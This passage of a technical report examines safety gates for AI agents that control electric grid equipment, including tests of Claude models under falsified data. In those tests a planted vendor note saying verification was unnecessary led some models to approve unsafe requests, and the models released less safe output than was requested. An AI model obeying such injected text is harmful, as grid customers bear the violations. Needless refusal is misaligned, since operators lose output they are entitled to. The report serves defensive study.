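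Xia's remedy adds evidence that the intruder can't alter. The ordinary gate must first approve the request. The software then picks the four smart meters where the twin predicts the largest rise in voltage, and requires at each of them that

meter reading + predicted rise ≤ 1.05.

The software doesn't pick the meters with the highest predicted voltage, because an intruder could keep the critical bus's meter out of the check by lowering the prediction there. Finally, the software carries out a quarter or half of the request as a trial and compares the actual voltage rise with the predicted one. If any step fails, the request goes to a human operator.

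Xia tested this on a 123-bus feeder with 26 solar systems and 1,654 requests, all deliberately chosen to be close to the voltage limit. The simulated intruder knew the grid model and controlled all the solar telemetry, but not SCADA or the smart meters.

| Check | Unsafe requests approved under attack | Safe requests refused without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gate with bad-data test | 95% | 3% |
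| The same, with a safety margin of 0.5% | 71% | 51% |
| The same, with a safety margin of 1% | 22% | 100% |
| New readings from the solar units, plus the predicted rise | 82% | 18% |
| Comparison of four smart meters with the state estimate | 58% | 4% |
| Four smart meters, plus the predicted rise | 3.2% | 21% |
| The same, with the trial step | 3.1% | 22% |

Without the attack, the ordinary gate would have stopped 99% of the unsafe requests. A safety margin helps little against an intruder who knows its size. Taking new readings from the same solar units does not help, because they are as false as the old ones. How the software uses the smart meters also matters, since comparing their readings with the estimate often fails. The intruder needs to falsify the estimate at only a few points, by amounts that could pass for meter error.

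The drawback is that the meter check refused 22% of safe requests. Xia's meters have errors with a standard deviation of about 0.3%, and most of the error stays the same from one reading to the next. The check refuses a safe request that would bring the voltage to 1.048 if a meter reads even 0.002 too high. This happens about 27% of the time with one meter, and more often with four. The meter check refused 56% of safe requests that would end within 0.25% of the limit, but only 1% of those that would end 0.75% to 1% below it.

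Most everyday requests would probably be further from the limit, so Xia suggests using the meters only when the predicted margin is small. This would require fewer readings but weaken the protection, because the intruder can falsify the predicted margin too. With the 1% safety margin, the intruder still made 22% of the unsafe requests look acceptable. If the software had skipped the meters whenever the predicted margin exceeded 1%, it would have approved all of those requests.

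Feeding the four meter readings into the state estimator instead let through more unsafe requests under attack than the direct check did. When Xia adjusted both methods to refuse about 10% of safe requests, the estimator approved 31.9% of unsafe requests under attack, while the direct check approved 8.4%. (On new cases, both refused 15% to 18% of safe requests.) The estimator combines the untampered readings with many others, and they typically removed only 16% of the false shift in voltage.

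Giving much less weight to all solar telemetry cut the estimator's figure to 10.4%, statistically indistinguishable from the direct check's. However, this requires the operator to decide in advance which source to distrust. The estimator with reduced weights did better than the direct check when the intruder controlled only the telemetry of the units that made the request, because it could also use untampered telemetry from the other units.

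### Attacks designed for the independent check

The direct check still relies on the twin's predicted rise. This was a serious flaw because the twin calculated the rise from each solar unit's reported output, which an intruder could falsify. Suppose a 100 kW unit is producing 20 kW and a request would raise its output by 60 kW. If its telemetry falsely shows 70 kW, the twin calculates that the unit can add only 30 kW before reaching its maximum. The predicted rise then falls from 0.006 to 0.003. Added to the accurate meter reading of 1.047, this gives a predicted voltage of exactly 1.05, so the request passes.

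The trial step also misses this error, which affects only the second half of the request. If the software releases the first half, the unit's actual output rises by 30 kW, as the twin predicts.

When Xia let the intruder design attacks for each method, the independent check approved 87% of unsafe requests and the two versions of the estimator each approved 98%. The repair was to calculate the rise from the output caps set by the operator instead of the reported output. After the repair, attacks aimed at the independent check still got 20% of unsafe requests approved, compared with 78% for the ordinary estimator with the meter readings and 36% for the estimator that gave less weight to solar telemetry.

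The remaining attacks exploit how solar equipment adjusts its reactive power as the voltage changes, which can still slightly distort the predicted rise. They mostly cause small violations. The independent check let through 1.7% of the requests that would have pushed the voltage above 1.055, while the ordinary estimator let through 43%.

A utility should plan with the 20% figure rather than the 3.1%, since a capable intruder would study the check first. Even 20% may be too low, because the simulated intruder chose from only 18 prepared attacks for each request, and a wider search might find better ones.

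### Wrong phase records

Records can be wrong without any attack. A feeder has three phase conductors, and a small solar unit usually connects to one of them. If the records list the wrong one, the digital twin predicts the voltage rise on the wrong conductor. Smart meters don't fully solve the problem, because matching each meter to its phase depends on the same records.

With this error, the ordinary gate approved 42% of unsafe requests and the full independent check approved 12%. The trial step matters more here than against false telemetry, since without it the independent check approved 28%. However, a trial of a quarter of the request often changed the voltage too little to distinguish from meter noise. A larger trial would reveal more, but it could itself push the voltage over the limit.

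The independent check also refused 30% of safe requests in these cases, which seems reasonable when the network model is wrong. When lines had a higher impedance than recorded, the check cut unsafe approvals from 24% to 10%. The bad-data test caught larger errors, such as a wrong switch position, but the ordinary gate then refused every safe request and would have kept doing so until someone corrected the record.

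### Three Claude models with falsified grid data

Xia also used language models as the agent. Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 could run the state estimator and the network twin, read up to 12 smart meters and try out part of a request. They could then approve all or part of the request, refuse it, or pass it to a person. They were compared with a simple script that trusted the estimate and the twin. Some runs included a form of prompt injection, a note from the company managing the solar units saying that verification was unnecessary.

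The table shows how many unsafe requests led to a violation, first without a gate and then with the independent check applied to the same decisions.

| Agent | False data (29 unsafe requests) | False data and the note (29) | Wrong phase records (23) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | 29 → 1 | 29 → 1 | 13 → 2 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 0 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 4 → 1 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 1 → 0 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

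The models read smart meters in 89% to 100% of cases without being told to, detected that the readings were above the estimate, and reduced, refused or escalated the requests. Xia had expected them to fail in the same way as the ordinary gate.

The note undid this in a few cases. Haiku approved two unsafe requests without reading any meters. Sonnet read 12 meters before approving one unsafe request, but all 12 were at the solar units that had made the request, not where the twin predicted the largest rise.

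Adding the independent check's rules to the models' instructions had no clear benefit. When phase records were wrong, violations fell from four to one for Haiku but rose from one to four for Sonnet and from zero to two for Opus. These counts are too small to show a real difference. A script that followed the written rules exactly caused six violations, so the rules themselves were part of the problem. Rules simple enough for a prompt are less precise than the check's statistical tests.

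The models were also more cautious than necessary. When the data were correct and the requests safe, they released only 68% to 76% of the requested solar output. The trusting script combined with the independent check released 96%.

In another experiment, the models could call the independent check as a tool. In the voluntary version, the simulated grid carried out whatever the model decided. In the compulsory version, it applied the settings a model approved only if the check had accepted exactly those settings. All the runs with false data included the note.

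| Agent | Runs that used the check when it was voluntary | Violations in 164 unsafe requests, voluntary → compulsory | Safe output released, voluntary → compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 93% | 10 → 12 | 77% → 72% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 100% | 11 → 14 | 81% → 79% |
| Script that never uses the check | 0% | 72 → 0 | 97% → 0% |

Making the check compulsory did not reduce the models' violations, because the models already used it nearly every time. The remaining violations came from the check's own mistakes, almost all caused by wrong phase records. The small increases in violations and losses of output could both be due to chance.

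The evidence for a compulsory check comes from the script, which caused 72 violations when it could ignore the check. A utility can't be sure that its next model, or the same model after a more persuasive note, will behave like Sonnet rather than the script. The experiments covered one family of models and one feeder, and the attackers did not adapt to how the models behaved.

### What happens after the snapshot

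Both TwinGridShield and the independent check predict a single steady state, but the grid keeps changing after an action. In Xia's simulation, for example, the automatic voltage regulators stay fixed while the action takes place. A typical regulator changes the voltage by about 0.006 per step, so if an approved request brought the voltage to 1.046 and a regulator stepped up a minute later, the voltage would exceed the limit. TwinGridShield's linear power flow doesn't calculate voltages.

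An action can also start oscillations that steady-state calculations don't reveal. Agents that run time-based simulations are only starting to appear. According to *AgentiGrid* (2026), none of them checks its results against stability criteria, except to rank contingencies by severity. *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (2026) provides a test for such agents, and scores whether they respect engineering restrictions separately from whether they reach the right result.

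Another approach is a filter that continuously adjusts commands, by as little as possible, to keep the grid's frequency or line flows within limits. *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (2026) describes such filters and their open problems. A filter inside a solar unit's inverter must handle measurement delays and errors, and researchers don't yet know how to guarantee that it can always find a command within the equipment's limits.

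### Sequences of safe actions

Two actions that are each safe alone can break a limit together. Suppose the voltage at a bus is 1.044, and two requests would each raise it by 0.004. If the gate checks both against the same snapshot, it predicts 1.048 each time and approves both, but together they will raise the voltage to 1.052, which is over the limit.

To prevent this, the gate must track what it has already approved. *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (2026) does this with a Petri net, a diagram in which actions use up and produce tokens. In the example, the remaining 0.006 of headroom could be represented as six tokens, with each request needing four. After the first approval only two are left, so the gate refuses the second request. The method also accounts for events the gate can't control, which in a grid could mean keeping some headroom in reserve in case a line trips.

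An agent may retry a request that the gate has refused. If each attempt at an unsafe request had an independent 3.1% chance of approval, 20 attempts would have a 47% chance of at least one approval. The risk would be lower with Xia's meters, because most of their error is the same at every reading, but a gate should still limit repeated attempts.

Blocking unsafe actions also doesn't ensure that an agent finishes its task safely. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) cites tests in which enforcement software stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. According to *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026), grid agents have a similar gap because they often check whether the final schedule is feasible without proving that every step toward it is safe.

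The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 shows how reasonable actions can together contribute to a failure, though no AI was involved. Half an hour before the blackout, power began to oscillate across the European grid. According to slides from EPRG (2026), an energy research group at the University of Cambridge, operators responded by reconnecting ten 400 kV lines, reducing exports to France and switching off some reactors, which are devices that lower the voltage.

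According to the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, these steps stopped the oscillations but raised the voltage, which stayed within its permitted range. A gate that checked each step only against the voltage limits would presumably have approved them all. The steps left the grid with less room for the rapid voltage rise that followed, though the blackout had several other causes, including generators that did not control voltage effectively and some that disconnected too early.

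### Refusals that cause harm

When TwinGridShield blocks a command, it takes no other action, which is safe only if the grid is already safe. Suppose a line rated at 100 MW carries 110 MW, and an agent proposes a change that would reduce the flow to 104 MW. The predicted flow is still above the rating, so TwinGridShield blocks the change and the line continues to carry 110 MW. The experiment with wrong loads and ratings excluded cases in which the grid was already beyond its limits.

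In an emergency, a better rule would permit an action that reduces a violation without creating a new one. An intruder could exploit this rule by faking an emergency, so the gate would have to confirm the violation with independent evidence.

How strict a gate should be depends on how much harm an unnecessary refusal does, as with switching to a conventional method. If the action would raise the output of some solar units, refusing it wastes only a little energy, so the gate should refuse even when there is only a small chance that the action is unsafe. If the action would disconnect some customers to prevent a blackout, refusing a safe action may do as much harm as carrying out an unsafe one, in which case the gate should refuse only when the action is more than 50% likely to be unsafe. A single threshold for all commands would therefore be too lax for some and too strict for others.

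A slow decision can do the same harm as a refusal. Just before the Iberian blackout, only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was in use. Operators had to switch the reactors by hand and could not connect the rest in time. Spain's AC links to France and Morocco disconnected only 24 seconds after the first large loss of generation. Smart meter readings take minutes to arrive on request, so neither Xia's check nor most human reviews could have finished in that time. For events this fast, engineers have to check emergency actions in advance and let conventional automatic equipment carry them out.

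## Operators, network placement and testing before use

An action gate restricts what an AI agent can do to the grid. A utility also has to decide where on its network to run the model, who reviews the output, and how much to test the model before relying on it. So far, the law settles few of these questions, and most of the detailed advice is voluntary.

### Layers of an industrial network

Engineers often describe industrial networks with the Purdue model, which sorts equipment into levels, from field devices up to business computers. Levels 0 to 3 are operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor or control physical equipment. The table follows *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight other agencies from the US and six allied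 countries.

| Level | Examples in a grid | AI uses that the agencies describe |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Voltage sensors, breakers | Source of data for training models |
| 1: local controllers | Remote terminal units | Small pretrained models that detect anomalies or balance load |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA, operators' displays | Predictive models that look for early signs of equipment trouble |
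| 3: site-wide supervision | Archives of operating data | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office systems | Language models and agents for business processes, analysis of exported data |

According to the agencies, predictive models typically run at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5. This describes common practice and doesn't forbid other placements. Their firmest statement is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because the models can invent plausible but false information.

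The agencies use "safety" to mean physical safety, but they don't define a safety decision. A model that determines whether a line is dead before a crew touches it is clearly making one. A model that recommends an outage is a harder case because the operator formally makes the decision, but an operator who accepts every recommendation has in effect left it to the model.

Control-room assistants fit these levels poorly. A tool like CAISO's outage review mostly compares records, so it could probably work from exported data. eGridGPT's design depends on live SCADA readings, which would put a language model much closer to level 2.

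### Data out, no standing way in

The agencies prefer designs in which the OT network pushes data out. Software inside the network selects the readings the model needs and sends them over a one-way link to a buffer, which staff can audit. The model reads from the buffer and has no persistent access to the OT network. An attacker who takes over the model by prompt injection then has no direct route to a breaker.

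This arrangement does not protect against false readings or an operator who believes bad advice. The copy is also always somewhat out of date. If the flow on a line rises by 2 MW a minute and the copy is five minutes old, a line shown at 95 MW already carries 105 MW.

The exported archive needs protection too. CISA and its partners warn that centralised operating data can help attackers cause more targeted damage. The attacks that Liu and colleagues studied used old SCADA records instead of a grid model, so a stolen archive could be enough to prepare false readings that pass the usual test.

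An agent that acts on equipment can't work over a strictly one-way link, so the utility has to open a path inward. It seems best to make the action gate the only such path and to store the equipment's credentials on the OT side. The agencies advise utilities to limit AI control that has no human in the loop, but they don't rule out agents that act on equipment.

The agencies also want a way to disable or bypass the AI. The utility should set thresholds for returning to conventional automation or manual control, and write the bypass into its safety and incident procedures. Contracts should let the operator switch off AI features and require vendors to report signs that a model can give improper advice. The agencies suggest asking whether the product can run without a constant connection to the vendor's cloud. A bypass helps only if the fallback method still works, so a utility would be wise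 to switch the AI off on a schedule and check that the old software, data feeds and staff can still do the job.

The agencies recommend continuously refining models with new OT data, but this requires more care than their advice suggests. As in the example of the drifting meter, a model that keeps learning can come to treat faulty readings as normal, which hides the fault.

### The case for closer integration

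Laboratories that develop these tools argue that operators need the most help when conditions are worst. *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, a set of slides by Kroposki of NLR, begins with the Texas storm of February 2021, when demand reached 69 GW against an expected extreme winter peak of 67 GW. The slides describe a control room that receives 1,000 alarms an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds, and a tool that could study 1,000 scenarios in half an hour. No operator can read alarms that fast or run that many studies by hand, so Kroposki wants more automation, especially in emergencies.

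Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024) write in *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* that the roughly 140 primary and backup transmission control centres in the US process data from hundreds of thousands of substations every few seconds. They see uses for generative AI in forecasting and in estimating the grid's state where instruments are missing. ERCOT says machine learning could give its operators faster recommendations at critical moments. A model that works only from delayed copies of the data on the business network would be of limited use for these tasks.

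The argument makes a strong case for the need but has weaker evidence, since models often make large errors in unfamiliar conditions like the Texas storm. Choi and colleagues themselves call for rigorous testing and human oversight. They also expect pretrained models to make utilities less dependent on AI experts, whereas CISA and its partners worry that operational technology staff may misread AI outputs or be unable to troubleshoot a failed system. Both could be right, because a tool that is easy to install can still be hard to troubleshoot.

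Operators need to test the benefits of AI as much as its risks. Idaho National Laboratory's *Cognito Workbook 2026* (2026), a guide for utilities and grid operators, cites cross-industry figures in which 95% of organisations report little or no measurable return on AI. It attributes most failures to a poor fit between business needs and the organisation's capabilities, and only a minority to the technology.

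### Human approval as a safeguard

Nearly everyone who proposes AI for control rooms keeps a person in charge. PNNL's *An Electric Grid That Thinks Ahead* (2024), for instance, from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, combines machine learning with human expertise in the loop. How much protection this gives depends on how often the person catches a bad proposal. If a share p of proposals is unsafe and the reviewer catches a share h of those, then

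p(1 − h)

of all proposals are both unsafe and approved. With p = 1%, a reviewer who catches 90% lets through one unsafe proposal per 1,000, and a reviewer who catches 40% lets through six.

Time is the most obvious limit on h. CAISO's analysts spent about 40 hours a day on some 700 new outage requests, or 3.4 minutes each. The agents would save time only if the analysts looked less closely at some requests, presumably those the agents didn't flag. Any dangerous request that the agents missed would be among those.

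The form of the question also matters. In an example in Kroposki's slides, an alarm assistant shows the operator yes-or-no questions during a storm about whether to restart a communication link, rerun the power flow or redispatch generators. Each takes the same one-letter answer, although rerunning a study is harmless and redispatch changes the output of real power stations. Substations have also stopped reporting, so the suggestion to redispatch may be based on incomplete data, which an operator with another alarm due in 3.6 seconds is unlikely to investigate.

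CISA and its partners warn that false alarms can distract operators and lead to further human error, and that heavy reliance on AI can erode the skills needed to run equipment by hand. These concerns are reasonable, but the agencies give no measurements.

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that measures how often grid operators catch a generative model's bad recommendations. In NRT-Bench, language models played the operators, and in the tests on the Greek network, software approved the proposals. Researchers have developed ways to measure operators' trust and workload with an AI recommender, but only in small pilots. Certrec reports that PNNL is setting up a test bed where grid operators can try AI tools without real-world consequences. Tests there could show how often operators catch bad recommendations.

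The best measurements of automation bias come from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists classified mammograms while seeing suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
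| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. Grid operators have other instruments to consult, and an overloaded line may be easier to judge than a mammogram, so these percentages don't apply to them. But wrong suggestions probably make operators less accurate too.

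*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examines whether doctors lost skill at four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI system for detecting growths. In examinations done without the AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% within a few months afterwards. The study was observational, and other changes at the clinics could explain part of the drop.

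Grid operators could lose skill in a similar way. Kroposki cites a theory that experts make judgements by recognising a situation as similar to one they have handled before and acting on that. If an assistant always supplies the similar case, operators get less practice at finding it themselves.

The display can show the raw readings behind a proposal, along with at least one from an instrument the model didn't use. CISA and its partners similarly advise training staff to check AI output against other sensors or their own senses. Operators can practise without the AI, and trainers can insert wrong recommendations into simulator sessions to measure h directly. But if an operator catches 18 of 20 planted errors, the operator's true catch rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%, so the utility would need to pool results from many sessions.

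### Testing in stages

CISA and its partners recommend starting on test infrastructure, then moving to more realistic systems that include physical hardware, and only then going into production. A fuller sequence for a grid might be as follows.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it will miss |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of past events | Errors in known storms and outages, poor handling of real data | How the grid would have responded to different actions |
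| Simulated faults and attacks | Limits of the model, weak defences | Faults and attacks that nobody thought of |
| Hardware in the loop | Delays, unit errors, failed connections | Most human behaviour |
| Running beside operators without authority | False-alarm rate, errors in current conditions | Over-reliance, rare events |
| Limited use | Effects on staff and on the grid | Rare events, behaviour with wider powers |

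A replay has to use the data as they arrived, including gaps and late readings, not the later corrected archive. A language model has probably been trained on accounts of well-known events such as the 2021 Texas storm, so it may repeat what the investigators later recommended. Testers can reduce this problem by changing names and dates, or by using events that the utility never made public.

When the model proposes an action that operators didn't take, the recording can't show what would have happened next. Estimating the outcome requires a simulator, which can also combine faults with unfamiliar conditions, such as a cold spell when a tenth of the meters fail.

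In 2026, the US Department of Energy launched two testbeds for checking AI systems before use, both developed with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Utilities and vendors can upload a model to the first, Mjölnir, and run adversarial tests on it. According to the department's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026), the results indicate how likely the model is to behave unsafely or leak sensitive data, and let users compare models directly.

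The second, Stormbreaker, tests language models and agents. The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) describes two methods. "Configuration transfer" changes one or more parts of the system, such as the prompt, the tools or the environment, and measures the effect. This is useful because a safeguard can work with one model but not another, as NRT-Bench showed. "Limit discovery" makes a scenario harder until the model fails. For example, testers might remove 5% of the meter readings, then 10%, and so on until the agent recommends an unsafe action. The department gives no test results in either announcement, so the testbeds show what utilities could measure but not yet how robust any model is.

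Public benchmarks can test an agent's engineering work. In *PowerAgentBench-SS*, Mylonas, Foti and colleagues (2026) ask an agent to find the most dangerous pairs of line or transformer outages on a 39-bus grid. The agent may run exact calculations for only 80 of the 1,035 pairs, so it has to use rougher screening tools to decide which to check. It then submits a ranked list of up to 20 pairs. A hidden program scores the list against all 1,035, and a log records every tool call.

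Their most useful idea is to give no credit for a correct claim that the agent didn't check. If D is the set of dangerous cases, D̂ the cases that the agent reported and V the cases that it calculated exactly, the false-safe rate is

|D \ (D̂ ∩ V)| / |D|,

the share of dangerous cases missing from the checked part of the report. An agent that guesses well but calculates nothing scores 100%, the worst possible result.

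The false-safe rate in this pilot can rank agents but doesn't show how safe any of them is. Mylonas and colleagues label the worst 5% of pairs, 52 in all, as dangerous, but a report can hold only 20. Even a perfect agent would therefore miss 32 and have a false-safe rate of 62%. The pilot also doesn't check voltages, and its eight test cases share one network layout. The agents included three locally run language models and GPT-5.5, which differed in whether they used their calculations well, repeated them or submitted a report at all.

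A companion benchmark, *PowerAgentBench-Dyn*, includes a task in which agents check models of the grid's dynamic behaviour against system operators' quality criteria. *PowerBench* (2026) tests retrieval and reasoning on synthetic data. Several frontier models did reasonably well on questions about a single device but struggled when they had to analyse several devices together. Many failures came after the model had retrieved the evidence it needed, so better search would not have fixed them.

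Hardware-in-the-loop tests connect real controllers or relays to a simulated grid that runs in real time. They can expose faults such as a command sent in kilowatts to a device that interprets commands in megawatts, or a response that arrives after the device has timed out. Kroposki proposes NLR's ARIES platform for these tests because it can connect AI in a virtual environment to physical equipment and real data.

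In the next stage, the model runs on live data but has no authority to act. If it makes no serious error in n independent cases, the testers can be 95% confident that its serious error rate is below about 3/n. To get below one in 10,000, they would need 30,000 cases, which would take 104 days if the model gave advice every five minutes. They would need longer than that because consecutive cases resemble each other, and because they would learn little about January from a test run only in summer.

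It seems best to hide the AI's advice from operators at first and compare it afterwards with what they did. Once operators can see the advice, their decisions are no longer an independent standard for judging it, but the utility can begin to observe over-reliance only at that stage.

Limited use should start with actions that are easy to reverse, such as small changes to the output of a few batteries, with a written rule for when to withdraw the model. A high approval rate could mean either that the model's proposals are sound or that operators have stopped checking them. Any later change to the model, its prompt or its tools requires repeating at least the replay and simulation stages.

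### Binding rules in late 2026

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets mandatory reliability standards, which apply to an AI tool mainly according to what the tool does and which equipment it interacts with. Certified operators must staff the real-time positions, and transmission operators must assess the state of their system at least every 30 minutes. A utility that uses AI for this assessment remains responsible for it.

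NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards cover, among other things, network access, software changes and suppliers. A newer standard, CIP-015-1, requires monitoring inside the protected network and takes effect in stages over the next few years. None of these standards sets a maximum error rate for an AI model. They apply to the high-voltage system and mostly exclude local feeders like the one in Xia's experiments.

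According to Kroposki's slides, the CIP standards currently allow no cloud service, so NLR designs its assistant to run on the utility's own computers, even on a laptop. This keeps grid data in-house and removes a route for attackers. It also limits the choice of model, which may make wrong answers more likely, because the small models in the earlier tests of grid questions did worse than the largest one.

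The EU AI Act of 2024 sets explicit robustness requirements for high-risk AI systems, which include safety components in the management and operation of the electricity supply. These are, roughly, components that protect the physical infrastructure or people's health and safety. An agent that disconnects overloaded lines might qualify, while a demand forecaster used for trading probably wouldn't. High-risk systems must perform consistently and, as far as possible, withstand errors and faults in their inputs, for example through backup plans. If a system keeps learning, its developers must limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into later training. Developers must also address poisoned training data and adversarial examples. The Act also requires automatic logs and human oversight, and overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's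 output.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027. The Act sets no numerical thresholds, so a utility will have to show that its tests were adequate under whatever technical standards emerge.

### Reconstructing what an AI system did

On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to file a complete inventory of their AI uses within 60 days, along with their policies and procedures. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that the commission's concerns include hallucinations, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness", and that it will compare the utilities' procedures with accepted governance frameworks. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) adds that utilities must report twice a year and state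 whether each system uses classical machine learning or generative AI.

An inventory shows where AI is in use but not how often it is wrong. To measure that, a utility has to be able to reconstruct individual decisions, and most utilities could not, according to the expert who spoke to Wilden. Rerunning the model can't replace a record, because language models usually include some randomness and may answer the same question differently. Asking the model to explain itself afterwards doesn't help much either, since in Bahi and Masrur's simulation the explanation sometimes misstated the command it came with.

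CISA and its partners recommend logging inputs and outputs with timestamps, and giving the AI an identity in the logs that differs from any person's or ordinary machine's. For a language-model agent on the grid, a usable record would also need:

- the version of the model, its instructions and the network model;
- the readings as received, with marks for missing or reconstructed values;
- every document retrieved and every tool result;
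- what the operator saw, how long they took, and what they approved or changed.

Intruders would try to alter this record too, so it should sit where neither the model nor its usual accounts can write over it.

An AI tool's decisions to ignore events are the hardest to audit. An opinion article in Utility Dive describes a security system that flags 10,000 events a day and an AI tool that passes on 500. If an auditor asked under CIP-015-1 why the tool dismissed the other 9,500, most utilities couldn't answer. The numbers are illustrative, but an assistant that filters grid alarms has the same problem. Staff could check a random sample of the dismissals. If they found no mistakes in 300, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% were wrong, which in this example still allows up to about 95 wrongly dismissed events a day.

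Vendors may resist giving utilities this much detail. Arizona's regulators have opened a docket on AI in utilities, and EEPower's *Arizona's AI Docket Previews What Utilities Will Need to Prove* argues that a utility should never be able to cite a vendor's trade secrets as its reason for failing to account for a decision. It proposes confidential filings for sensitive details, like those utilities already make under the CIP standards. A utility can only file records it has, so the contract needs to include the right to the logs before the system goes into use.
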